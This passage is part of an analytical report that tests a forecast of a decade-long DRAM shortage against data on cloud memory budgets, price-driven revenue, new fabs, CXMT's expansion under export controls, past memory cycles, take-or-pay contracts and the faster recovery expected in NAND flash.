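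TrendForce suggests that the providers could either spend more in total or economise on memory, and either would probably lower the 68%. If memory spending matched the forecast and all other capital spending grew 20% instead of shrinking, total capital spending would have to rise 66% in 2027, and memory's share would be 62%. To economise on memory, the providers could fit smaller modules, order AI chips with less HBM, or use chips with a model built permanently into the circuitry. The 68% is therefore best read as a measure of the pressure on budgets, and it probably overstates the share the providers will actually spend on memory.

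It also implies that the providers' spending on memory can't rise much faster than their total budgets after 2027, which matters for a ten-year forecast. Memory's share of the budget grows by nearly half between 2026 and 2027, to 68%, and another increase of that size would leave them buying nothing but memory. Whether the budgets can keep rising depends on whether AI earns enough to pay for them.

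### How much of the rise is price

Most of the growth in DRAM revenue in 2026 comes from higher prices. TrendForce forecast in May that revenue would rise 303%, to $618.7 billion. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that SK hynix expected the industry's DRAM demand, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the mid-20s. If that means 25%, revenue would grow only 25% at 2025 prices, so the average price per bit would have to more than triple to reach TrendForce's forecast. Even 25% may be too high, since Counterpoint found that third-quarter shipments were only about 4% above the year before.

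Rising prices were already driving DRAM revenue growth at the start of the boom. In the fourth quarter of 2025, revenue rose 29.4% from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), but Samsung and SK hynix shipped only slightly more memory and Micron shipped about 4% less.

The 2027 budget figures also depend heavily on price. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reproduces TrendForce's quarterly figures for server DDR5. Compounding them gives a price at the end of 2026 about 3.7 times that of a year earlier, and an average price for 2026 about 3.05 times that earlier level. So even if prices stayed flat throughout 2027, that year's average would be 21% higher than 2026's. Combined with a 27% increase in the amount of memory bought, this would raise spending by 54%, less than half of the 117% increase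 that TrendForce's estimates require.

HBM could supply some of the rest. Its contract price barely moved in 2026, but TrendForce thinks it could rise 70% to 140% in 2027. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that HBM was selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing about three times as much to make, so memory makers have little reason to keep making it without a price increase. But even with a 140% rise, HBM would have to account for about 42% of the providers' memory spending in 2026 to close the gap, if flash behaved like server DRAM. It probably accounts for much less, because its price is so close to that of conventional DRAM. The August estimates therefore seem to require the price of conventional server memory to rise much further, but TrendForce later forecast that contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027.

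Demand could still be strong, since sales figures leave out unfilled orders. The figures support Chen's view that DRAM is short now, but they are poor evidence that the shortage will last ten years. Even a fairly small gap between supply and demand can triple the price, and the next few factories might close a gap that small.

### Robots, driverless vehicles and satellites

Chen's forecast for the 2030s depends on AI moving into physical objects, which Tom's Hardware reported could number in the tens of billions. On its June earnings call, the memory maker Micron likewise described humanoid robots and fully autonomous vehicles as signs of a "robust long-term demand environment". A company that sells memory can be expected to take this view, and the phrase is too vague to check.

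A rough calculation shows which of Chen's devices could add substantially to DRAM demand. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $192.6 billion, and October's contract price for DDR5 was about $26 per gigabyte. Dividing revenue by price suggests that the world makes about 7.4 billion gigabytes of DRAM a quarter, or roughly 30 billion a year. The true figure could be 50% higher, since many buyers pay less than that record price, but the estimate should be the right order of magnitude. The number of devices and the memory in each are assumptions, deliberately set high.

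| Devices built each year | DRAM in each | Total DRAM | Share of present output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion small devices | 1 GB | 2 billion GB | 7% |
| 10 million humanoid robots | 64 GB | 0.6 billion GB | 2% |
| 90 million driverless vehicles | 128 GB | 11.5 billion GB | 38% |
| 10,000 satellites | 1,000 GB | 0.01 billion GB | 0.03% |

Two billion small devices a year would add up to 20 billion over a decade, which fits Chen's "tens of billions", but they would need only 7% of today's DRAM output. Satellites would add little demand unless companies start putting whole data centres into orbit. Demand from unmanned factories and shops is hard to estimate because much of their computing might happen in data centres, where forecasts of server demand already include it.

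Only the vehicles would make a large difference. But 90 million is roughly the number of vehicles the world builds in a year, so that row would require every new vehicle to be driverless. If a tenth were driverless, those vehicles would need 1.2 billion gigabytes. Servers are a much bigger source of growth. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules account for 51% of DRAM output in 2026, so a 27% increase would add about 4 billion gigabytes in 2027 alone.

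Output will grow as well. If it rose 20% a year, it would be more than six times as large in ten years, and a completely driverless car industry would then need about 6% of it. That would still be enough to move prices if it came as a surprise, but carmakers plan models years ahead, so memory makers would have more warning than they had of the boom in language models. The uses on Chen's list add something to the case for growing demand, but they cannot sustain a ten-year shortage by themselves, and most of the extra demand would have to come from data centres.

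### Demand lost to high prices

While data centres buy more memory, other customers are buying less. By the end of 2025, phone and laptop makers had begun raising prices and cutting memory. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025) predicted that the cheapest phones would go back to 4 GB of DRAM. Makers of cheap laptops cannot cut as much, because the processor and operating system need a certain minimum, so they have to charge more or sell fewer. According to I-Connect007's *Revises Down 2026 Global Notebook Shipments to a 5.4% YoY Decline*, TrendForce later forecast that laptop shipments would fall 5.4% in 2026, to about 173 million. It said the fall could reach 10.1% if memory price rises did not slow by the second quarter and brands could not pass on the cost. Price rises did not slow much. By July, industry experts cited in DIGITIMES's *AI搶食DRAM供給 平價手機2027年恐大幅萎縮* (2026)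 feared that cheap smartphones might disappear within a few years.

Ten million fewer laptops, with 16 GB each, would free only about half of one percent of the world's DRAM output. The expected drop in phone shipments would free more. If shipments were about 1.25 billion in 2025, the 16.7% fall that IDC forecasts for 2026 would mean some 210 million fewer phones. At 8 GB each, those phones would have used about 1.7 billion gigabytes, or 4% to 6% of output. In the earlier illustration, a 5% gap moved prices by 67%, so the drop in phone shipments may be keeping DRAM prices considerably lower than they would otherwise be.

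Chen could answer that these buyers have only postponed their purchases. If prices fell, people with ageing phones would replace them and manufacturers would put back the memory they had taken out. That seems right, and it makes a sudden collapse in prices less likely. But it supports a forecast of healthy sales at lower prices rather than the shortage Chen forecast. Some of the demand may also not return once people have got used to keeping a phone for five years.

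There is also a limit to how much more memory can be diverted from phones and laptops to servers. The extra server memory that TrendForce expects in 2027 equals about 14% of all the DRAM made in 2026. If total output grows by less than that, the supply left for other devices will shrink again.

Cloud providers can postpone buying ordinary servers, but they can hardly postpone the ones that hold their new AI processors. Micron estimates in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that server shipments grew by a percentage in the high teens in 2025, so many of the servers now in use are fairly new. Plans can also change quickly. In August TrendForce expected the four largest Chinese cloud providers to raise their capital spending by more than 80% in 2026, but by early December some Chinese companies were delaying DRAM purchases because of the price.

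Server purchases that are postponed mostly still happen within ten years. A company that decides to keep its servers for six years instead of five buys almost no replacements for one year and then carries on much as before, so its total purchases for the decade barely change. But if several large providers made that decision in the same year, just as new factories opened, DRAM could easily be in surplus that year. That would refute Chen's forecast if it is read as predicting a shortage in every year.

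## Whether new factories can catch up

Chen expects the three largest memory makers to expand cautiously, and he expects Chinese makers to struggle because equipment is hard to get and factories take years to build. Construction time explains why a shortage that began in 2025 will outlast 2026, but it doesn't by itself explain a ten-year shortage, because a memory maker can plan, build and fill a factory in three or four years.

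### How memory makers add supply

A memory maker prints hundreds of chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart. It can supply more bits by processing more wafers, which eventually requires a new factory, or by fitting more bits on each wafer, which requires a denser manufacturing process.

SK hynix's planned Y2 factory in Yongin, South Korea, gives an idea of how long a new factory takes. According to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026), the company's board approved Y2 in August 2026. Construction starts in July 2027, and the first cleanroom, a hall with air pure enough for chipmaking, should be ready in June 2029. SK hynix then has to install the machines and adjust the process until most of the chips on each wafer work. Each wafer then takes 12 to 16 weeks to process and can go through more than 1,000 steps, according to Valyu. Y2 is therefore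 unlikely to ship chips in large numbers before 2030, more than three years after the board's decision.

Money can shorten this wait but not remove it. In June Micron blamed slow construction on a lack of skilled building workers, complicated permits and the need for more electricity. One shortcut is to buy an existing building. In January 2026 Micron announced a plan to buy the chipmaker Powerchip's factory at Tongluo, Taiwan, for $1.8 billion, and it expected meaningful DRAM output there from the second half of 2027. Cleanrooms usually take about two years to build, but TweakTown (2026) reports that CXMT has cut this to about twelve months.

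A memory maker can adopt a denser process without a new building by replacing some of the machines on an existing line. It loses output during the changeover and at first throws away many faulty chips, but once the process works well, it gets many more bits from each wafer. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) calculate in *Memory Mania* that Samsung's newest process, 1c, puts about 70% more bits on a wafer than 1a, which is two generations older. But DRAM density only roughly doubled over the past decade, growing about 7% a year, compared with about a hundredfold per decade in the industry's best years.

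Memory makers also keep switching to denser processes during a slump, because each switch lowers the cost per bit. Supply can therefore keep growing long after demand has stopped growing.

### Why HBM takes so much factory space

HBM uses far more wafer area per bit than conventional DRAM. Its chips are larger for the same capacity because they need room for thousands of vertical connections to the chips above and below. Stacking also wastes some good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of surviving the process, about 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only about 72% of sixteen-layer stacks would.

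SK hynix said in 2024 that HBM needed at least twice as much production capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same output, according to TechPowerUp. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts the ratio at more than three to one, and Micron says it rises with every generation of HBM. At three to one, a memory maker that moves 30,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM gets only as many bits as 10,000 wafers of DDR5 would have produced.

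Whether a memory maker prefers to make HBM or DDR5 depends on revenue per wafer, less the cost of processing and stacking. HBM used to be much more profitable because buyers paid several times as much per bit. But HBM contracts usually fix the price for a year, and during that year the price of DDR5 multiplied. *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (Zafar, 2026) reports TrendForce's finding that by the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of 64GB DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. If the two sell for about the same price per bit, as TechInsights found in the second quarter, and HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, a DDR5 wafer brings in about three times as much revenue.

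Memory makers can use this in negotiations by telling Nvidia that they will use the wafers for DDR5 unless it pays more for HBM. That seems to be working. Micron said on its September earnings call that it had already contracted most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices, which narrowed the gap in profit margins with conventional DRAM (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*).

The same trade-off also works in reverse, which counts against Chen's forecast. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 500,000 wafers a month in 2028, about 17% of all DRAM wafers. They expect 100,000 of those to go to HBM, which would be 12% of the world's HBM wafers. These figures imply that HBM will take up roughly 28% of the world's DRAM wafers by then. If orders for AI processors fell and memory makers moved a third of those HBM wafers to conventional DRAM, the world's bit supply would rise by nearly 8% without any new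 factories. Even a smaller gap between supply and demand can move prices a great deal. A fall in AI spending would therefore lower memory prices both by cutting demand for HBM and by freeing wafers for conventional DRAM.

### The factories announced so far

Wang and colleagues track DRAM factories one by one. Their estimates, in thousands of wafers a month, add up as follows:

| Maker | End of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | End of 2028 |
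|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 50 | 110 | 880 |
| SK hynix | 595 | 60 | 90 | 745 |
| Micron | 385 | 90 | 115 | 590 |
| CXMT | 350 | 70 | 80 | 500 |
| Total | 2,050 | 270 | 395 | 2,715 |

Wafer capacity would grow 13% in 2027 and 17% in 2028. With another 7% a year from denser processes, bit supply would grow about 21% and then 25%, minus the bits lost to the shift to HBM. SK hynix expected demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2026. If demand keeps growing at that rate, the new capacity will be about enough to keep the shortage from getting worse in 2028, but not enough to end it.

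Most of the money is going to South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In* reports that SK hynix will spend 31 trillion won on Y1, its first Yongin factory. SK hynix says this pays for two building shells and six cleanrooms, the first of which will open in February 2027 instead of May. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026), the first batch of machines will process about 20,000 wafers a month, about 3% of the company's present capacity, although the whole factory should eventually process about 300,000.

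Y2 will cost another 35.2 trillion won, or about $25 billion, based on the combined dollar figure for Y2 and a NAND flash factory in w.media's *SK hynix invests US$ 38.1 billion in two new AI memory fabs*. The $26.5 billion that SK hynix raised from American investors in July would be about enough to cover it, though the company said that money was for HBM.

Samsung is building two factories at Pyeongtaek, P5 and P5 Fab 2. Their combined cost exceeds 160 trillion won, or about $112 billion, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, which cites the Seoul Economic Daily. Samsung had planned to build them one after the other but switched to building both at once after a request from the South Korean government.

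| Site | Announced cost | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Yongin Y1 | 31 trillion won ($22 billion) | About 300,000 wafers a month when full | First cleanroom in February 2027 |
| SK hynix, Yongin Y2 | 35.2 trillion won ($25 billion) | 1.13 million square metres, all for DRAM | First cleanroom in June 2029 |
| Samsung, P5 and P5 Fab 2 | Over 160 trillion won ($112 billion) | Together, about as much as Samsung's four existing Pyeongtaek factories | Main construction of P5 began in July 2026 |
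| Micron, Tongluo | $1.8 billion for the site | – | Output from the second half of 2027 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | – | – | Machines arrive in the second half of 2028 |

The Hiroshima date comes from EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Nanya plans to spend $6.2 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

These dates fit the years 2028 to 2035 that some accounts attribute to Chen, except that the new supply starts a year earlier. SK hynix intends to finish all four of its Yongin factories by 2033, twelve years sooner than it first planned. If the other three are as big as Y1, the site alone will have twice SK hynix's present capacity. Samsung plans six factories of its own in Yongin and wants to complete them by 2040 instead of 2047. Many of those will come too late to matter for Chen's forecast.

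Suppose the four makers keep adding capacity for 395,000 wafers a month each year after 2028, and density keeps growing 7% a year. By the end of 2035 they would have 2.7 times as much wafer capacity as at the end of 2026 and about 4.9 times the bit supply, or 19% growth a year. If demand at constant prices grew 25% a year over the same nine years, supply would meet only two-thirds of it, and Chen would be right that the new factories fall short. If demand grew 15% a year, supply would exceed demand by 40%.

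So the claim that the factories of 2028 to 2035 won't satisfy demand depends almost entirely on how fast demand grows, and the construction dates can't show whether it is true. The calculation also favors Chen, because memory makers would surely build faster than they did in 2028 if demand were growing 25% a year and prices were soaring. A factory approved in 2029 can be shipping chips by 2033.

### How far export controls hold back CXMT

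CXMT grew from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to a projected 350,000 at the end of 2026, according to Citrini Research figures reported by TweakTown (2026). Citrini projects that Micron will have 375,000.

However, CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer than its rivals do. Wang and colleagues expect it to have about 17% of the world's wafer capacity in 2027 but only 12% of bit shipments, which means roughly a third fewer bits per wafer than the average elsewhere. The difference in technology is larger than this, because CXMT's rivals use many more of their wafers for HBM, which produces fewer bits per wafer.

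The main reason is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which export controls keep out of China. CXMT uses older machines, which may have to print a fine pattern in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error. Wang and colleagues estimate that DDR5 costs CXMT over 30% more per bit to make than it costs Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. CXMT's next process, G5, should still be possible without EUV, since Micron made the equivalent generation without it, but later generations will be harder.

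CXMT hopes to get around the problem by changing the shape of the memory cell. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature their machines can print. Today's cells take up 6F². Standing the transistor upright can reduce this to 4F², which would fit up to 50% more cells on a chip with the same machines. Counterpoint Research (2026) suggests that export controls could backfire by pushing CXMT into such designs before its rivals, who want to get full value from equipment they already own. But Micron's president said in October that Micron had studied 4F² for 20 years and found no workable way to keep shrinking it, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Micron has an interest in saying so, though the length of its study gives the claim some weight.

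The controls have so far slowed CXMT less than people in the industry expected. Early in 2026, a report posted on SemiWiki, with data from the research firm Omdia, put CXMT's maximum at 240,000 wafers a month, and industry officials expected no growth for the rest of the year because of the equipment rules. By July, CXMT was at 320,000, according to Counterpoint Research. Chinese toolmakers are improving, and DIGITIMES reported in September that their machines had reached 35% of the equipment installed at local factories.

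CXMT plans to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035. Its July share sale raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.55 billion), about twice what its filings had said it needed. Its stated target is 30% of the DRAM market by 2030. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, describes plans for a sixth factory and names access to advanced tools as the bottleneck. The 30% target looks far-fetched, given that Counterpoint Research expects CXMT to have about 11% of bit shipments in 2028 and treats 20% by 2035 as a milestone.

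Chinese policy may reduce what the rest of the world gains from this expansion. Since December 2024, American rules have barred memory makers from selling advanced HBM to China, so the Chinese government wants CXMT to make it. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of CXMT's eight-layer HBM survives manufacturing and stacking. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November. Wang and colleagues also estimate that CXMT will add 150,000 wafers a month between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, but that 70,000 of them will go to HBM, leaving only 80,000 more for conventional DRAM.

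In the first quarter of 2026, the Chinese manufacturer CXMT sold its DRAM for only 5% to 10% less than the three market leaders charged. *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is trying to sell more chips abroad and is suing the Pentagon to get off a list of Chinese military companies.

Chen is therefore right that equipment limits CXMT, and probably right that CXMT can't end the shortage by itself in the next two years. His argument is less convincing over ten years. If CXMT tripled its capacity, it would have about 960,000 wafers a month, more than Samsung will have in 2028, and could make a lot of memory even with older technology.

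### What ended earlier booms

Patel and colleagues describe four earlier DRAM booms. In each, after a period of low investment, the industry could not meet the demand created by a new use for memory.

Windows set off a DRAM boom in 1993, as the memory in a typical PC rose from 1 or 2 megabytes to between 4 and 8. About twenty companies rushed to meet the demand. They announced roughly 50 factories in 1995 and 1996 alone, and prices fell by more than 60%. Smartphones and the first big cloud data centres set off another boom in 2010, but it was short. The contract price of one common DDR3 product fell 46% between the first half of that year and November.

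The 2017–18 peak is the closest parallel to today because cloud providers were the most important buyers then too. They were filling servers with much more memory than before, and memory makers earned record profits. The makers responded by adding factory capacity and moving to denser processes. Late in 2018, just as the new supply arrived, cloud providers slowed their purchases and used up the stock they had already bought, and prices slid into 2019.

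Memory makers were more cautious after that. When the pandemic set off a rush for laptops and servers, they mostly upgraded existing factories and built few new ones. This is presumably the lesson Chen has in mind. But the slump that followed was still severe. Customers had ordered two or three times what they needed during the shortage, so they had no reason to buy more when the rush ended. By the first quarter of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2025). KB Securities estimates that it now has under ten days' worth.

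The slump of 2022–23 is a serious problem for Chen's argument. He says memory makers have learned not to overbuild, and perhaps they had after 2019, but restraint did not protect them when demand fell. Customers may be hoarding again. Rationing encourages it, and Micron's head in Japan said in November that customers were getting about 50% of the DRAM they asked for.

Patel and colleagues found that past booms usually peaked and began to decline within one or two years. They expect this one to be bigger and longer, partly because denser processes now add so little. That seems reasonable, but even a boom twice as long as any before it could end by 2030.

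### Whether the three largest makers will hold back

There is a good economic reason to expect more restraint from three large companies than from twenty small ones. A company that raises its output pushes down the price of everything it sells, and a large company sells more. If *s* is a company's share of the market and *e* is the size of the price elasticity, then each 1% that it adds to its own output changes its revenue by about

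(1 − s ÷ e) per cent

The three leaders had nearly 90% of the market in the first quarter of 2026, or about 30% each, and CXMT had 8%. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.1, which is plausible over a few months, a leader that raises its output by 1% loses about 2% of its revenue, while CXMT gains 0.2% by doing the same. If it is −0.5, which is more realistic over the years a factory takes to build, the leader gains 0.4% and CXMT gains 0.8%. These figures ignore the cost of the factory and assume that nobody else reacts.

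Flooding the market this year would be foolish for Samsung, but building for 2030 might well be profitable. CXMT has reason to expand in either case, and its backers are also patient. Investment funds owned by the city of Hefei, which had paid for most of the company's first phase, kept their shares throughout 2023 even though CXMT's chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for that year.

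The formula also leaves out each manufacturer's fear that its rivals will expand. If SK hynix believes that Samsung will build new factories anyway, it will expect prices to fall even if it holds back, leaving it with less to sell at the lower price.

Micron's budget is the clearest evidence of what the leaders are doing, and it hardly looks cautious. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*, Micron originally planned capital spending of $18 billion for its 2026 financial year. Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that by March the plan had grown to more than $25 billion, with at least $10 billion more to come in 2027. In September Micron said it would spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half. That would make its 2027 budget nearly three times the original 2026 plan.

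The number of chips a factory can make doesn't depend on the share of revenue spent building it. Chen could object that Micron was investing only about a fifth of its $133.2 billion revenue in its 2026 financial year, whereas chipmakers in the mid-1990s invested over 30%. But Micron's revenue was so large because prices were high. In the quarter that ended in May, Micron (2026) kept 84.9 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, up from 39 cents a year earlier.

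A better defence of Chen's forecast is that companies can put up factory buildings without producing more chips. Most of the increase in Micron's spending will go on construction, and Samsung follows what Borecraft calls a "Shell First" strategy, putting up buildings before deciding how quickly to fill them. If demand disappoints, the companies can leave cleanrooms empty, which makes a glut somewhat less likely. But empty cleanrooms also make a long shortage less likely, because the slowest part of the work is already done and companies can respond to high prices much sooner.

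### What long-term agreements change

Memory makers used to negotiate most sales a quarter at a time, and buyers could walk away when prices fell. Micron's new agreements are "take-or-pay", so the customer has to pay for a fixed volume whether or not it still wants the memory. Most run for five years, to the end of 2030. The largest have a price ceiling near the market price of the second quarter of 2026, and a floor that would give Micron higher margins than it earned in the best quarter of any earlier boom.

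Micron had signed 16 of these agreements by June and 26 by the end of September, with about $150 billion of sales still to come under them. Customers have put up $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Joseph Chen's *Samsung: memory shortage to worsen in 2027* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

These agreements make it safer to build factories. Micron's finance chief said they let the company commit so much to construction because much of the output already has a buyer. Simon Chen's forecast depends on memory makers limiting construction, but guaranteed sales give them a reason to build.

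The agreements also discourage hoarding, because a customer that orders twice what it needs must pay for all of it. Orders under these agreements are therefore better evidence of real demand than the orders of 2021 were.

Buyers without a supply agreement face more volatile prices. Suppose that contracts fix 60% of the world's DRAM volume and the market has a surplus of 5%. Contracted buyers take only what they agreed to, so the remaining 40% of the market has to absorb the whole surplus, which is 12.5% of its volume. With an elasticity of −0.1, the open-market price would fall by 69%, compared with 39% if all buyers shared the surplus. Likewise, a 5% shortfall would nearly quadruple the open-market price, compared with a 67% rise if all buyers shared it. This currently hurts module makers, and Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the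 imbalance to get worse in 2027 as memory makers sign more agreements.

These contracts have not yet been through a slump. Micron's customers have put down deposits worth about a fifth of their remaining purchases. If open-market prices fell to half the contract floor, a customer might find it cheaper to lose its deposit and face a lawsuit than to pay, though it would more likely ask for better terms. Micron would then have to weigh the money against its relationship with a customer it hopes to supply for decades.

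Even if every customer honours its agreement with Micron, most of these agreements expire at the end of 2030, and the longest so far runs to 2031, about halfway through Chen's ten years. By then SK hynix should have machines running in Y2 and CXMT may have doubled its capacity, so buyers who accepted five-year commitments in 2026 will have more suppliers to choose from when they negotiate new ones.

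## Why NAND flash may ease before DRAM

TrendForce expects the NAND flash shortage to end in 2027, although Chen's argument about strong demand and cautious memory makers would apply almost as well to NAND as to DRAM. The two became scarce in the same AI boom, and several companies make both.

On 21 July 2026, a day after Chen's remarks began to circulate, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) put the 2026 NAND shortfall at 4% to 5% and forecast that supply would overtake demand in the second half of 2027. Nine days later, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimated a smaller DRAM shortfall for 2026, at 1% to 2%. TrendForce still expected NAND to recover first because it expected NAND supply to grow faster than demand in 2027, and DRAM supply to grow more slowly than demand.

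NAND makers had little spare factory space in 2026 because they were giving DRAM priority. They got most of their extra bits by moving existing lines to newer processes. TrendForce expected Korean, American and Japanese makers to continue this in 2027 and to expand a few existing sites, while Chinese makers installed new equipment and raised their share of world output to nearly 19%.

Servers used more than 40% of all NAND bits, and server demand was still growing. Phones and laptops used nearly another 40%, but TrendForce expected phone production to fall 15% to 20% in 2026 and laptop shipments to fall about 10%, with smaller declines in 2027.

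### Silicon Motion's warning

Silicon Motion designs controllers, the chips that manage the NAND flash inside phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). Its senior vice president Nelson Duann said in June 2026 that 2027 "is going to be the worst" year for NAND supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon Motion increases sales of SSD controllers amid NAND shortage*. In Shilov's full interview, *SMI's PCIe 6.0 SSD controller for consumer SSDs coming next year*, Duann said that demand could grow by around 100% in 2027 and that new factories would not produce much until late that year or early 2028.

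Wallace Kou, Silicon Motion's chief executive, expected the opposite order from TrendForce. Borecraft's *Memory and SSD shortages extending to 2028* reports that he expected DRAM supply to ease from late 2027, as big new factories opened, and NAND to stay tight for longer. This was plausible because memory makers had been putting their money into DRAM, and TrendForce had estimated that capital spending on NAND would grow only about 5% in 2026, to $22.2 billion. In July, Kou said that the memory shortage as a whole might not begin to ease until the second half of 2028 (Han, 2026, *Memory shortage to worsen in 2027 as AI inference strains supply*).

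Most of the disagreement is about data centres. TrendForce now expects NAND bit supply to grow 25% to 30% in 2027. If supply met 95% to 96% of demand in 2026, demand would have to grow by about 19% to 25% to use all of it. Suppose that phones, laptops and everything else buy the same amount as before, so that all the growth has to come from servers. How fast server demand must grow then depends on how much of the market servers already make up:

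| Servers' share of NAND demand in 2026 | Growth in server demand needed to use up the 2027 supply |
|---|---|
| 40% (close to TrendForce's estimate) | 47–62% |
| 75% (the middle of Duann's range) | 25–33% |

Duann said that data centres might receive 70% to 80% of NAND output. If so, fairly ordinary growth in AI would keep NAND short. But that range probably describes makers outside China. Duann also said that Chinese makers, which receive government support, are under pressure to supply local phone and PC companies. TrendForce's share seems better for the whole market, and with it, server demand for NAND would have to grow by about 50% in a single year to keep NAND short. That could happen. If server demand doubled, NAND would be short with either share.

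Silicon Motion also gains from some effects of a shortage. A laptop maker that halves the size of its SSDs to save money still needs one controller per drive. PC makers that can't get enough drives from NAND makers turn to module makers, most of which use Silicon Motion's controllers. Duann acknowledged that his company had "certainly benefited". His forecast for 2027 came partly from NAND suppliers he had met that morning. They may well have believed it, but a supplier negotiating prices has an incentive to tell customers that chips will be even harder to get next year.

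### How the end of the shortage moved closer

By November, the news supported TrendForce's forecast. Han's *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (2026) reported that suppliers were saying demand remained but prices could rise no further after about 18 months of increases. On 19 November, TrendForce brought its forecast forward. According to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026), it expected contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for every type of NAND product to fall from the second quarter. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) notes that TrendForce had previously expected the decline to start in the third quarter.

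On 1 December TrendForce added a forecast that the average NAND price in the fourth quarter of 2027 would be 20% to 25% lower than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026). If prices fall 2.5% in the first quarter, they would have to fall 6% to 8% in each of the next three to reach that range.

Spot prices were already falling much faster than that. TechSpot cites a Bank of America study in which the price of a 512-gigabit NAND chip fell as much as 32% in a quarter, to $14.30, and a 1-terabit chip fell 19%, to $24.90. Distributors were selling off their stock. TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise in the fourth quarter, but it had lowered its forecast to an increase of 8% to 13%, according to Evertiq.

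NAND and SSDs would still be expensive in 2027, even with the NAND shortage over. The same 1-terabit capacity cost $4.80 in July 2025, according to Han's *NAND prices double in six months; Phison CEO predicts years-long shortages*. Taking another 25% off the November 2026 spot price would leave it at about $18.70, nearly four times as much. TrendForce also expects NAND revenue to grow 29% in 2027, to $419.3 billion, as 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports. If memory makers sell all the extra bits, the average price per bit in 2027 would be about the same as in 2026.

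TrendForce has also been badly wrong about NAND before, with similar reasoning. In September 2025, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* described a dim outlook for the first half of 2026 because of weak phone sales, changes in server designs and expansion by YMTC, the largest Chinese NAND maker. Instead, the shortage got worse because cloud providers bought so much. By early 2026, TrendForce was forecasting that NAND prices would rise 85% to 90% in the first quarter alone, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges*. The November 2026 forecast has better support, since some cloud providers have now cut their orders.

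### The Chinese order cuts

Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud providers reduced their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM, cutting only orders outside their long-term agreements. In the middle of the quarter, Chinese providers began cutting their 2027 SSD orders too. This sequence comes from 권 (2026), *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, a South Korean account of TrendForce's findings.

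Chinese providers cut back for several reasons. They could not get enough AI processors, partly because China restricts purchases of foreign ones. They had large stocks of memory, and fierce price competition left them earning less from AI than they had hoped. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that a company still waiting for processors has reason to postpone buying the drives that would go with them. The same is true of DRAM, so the lack of processors explains why orders fell but not why the two markets reacted so differently.

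North American cloud providers quickly bought much of the DRAM that the Chinese companies had given up, so memory makers lost little business. The North American providers also raised their SSD forecasts, but by less than the Chinese companies had cut theirs, which left NAND makers with unsold drives.

The simplest explanation is that DRAM had enough waiting buyers to replace those who dropped out, while SSDs did not. In November, Micron's customers were still getting only about half of the DRAM they asked for. The waiting buyers took the chips as soon as they could, which is good evidence that DRAM really was short.

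The episode is weaker evidence about how long the queue for DRAM will last. The DRAM cut may have been smaller than the SSD cut because it excluded long-term agreements. Some of the buyers may also have been stocking up. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence*, a July report, had already noted that customers were buying early to protect themselves and that this was widening the deficit. The episode also made DRAM more dependent on a few North American companies. If those companies cut their orders too, it is hard to see who would replace them.

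### Why NAND supply grows more easily

NAND makers have more ways to increase a factory's output of bits than DRAM makers do. They stack memory cells in hundreds of layers and can add more, whereas ordinary DRAM has only one layer. They can also switch from the more common triple-level cells, which store three bits each, to quad-level cells (QLC), which store four. That gives a third more bits from the same number of cells, though QLC is slower and wears out sooner. No kind of NAND takes up factory space on the scale that HBM does in DRAM.

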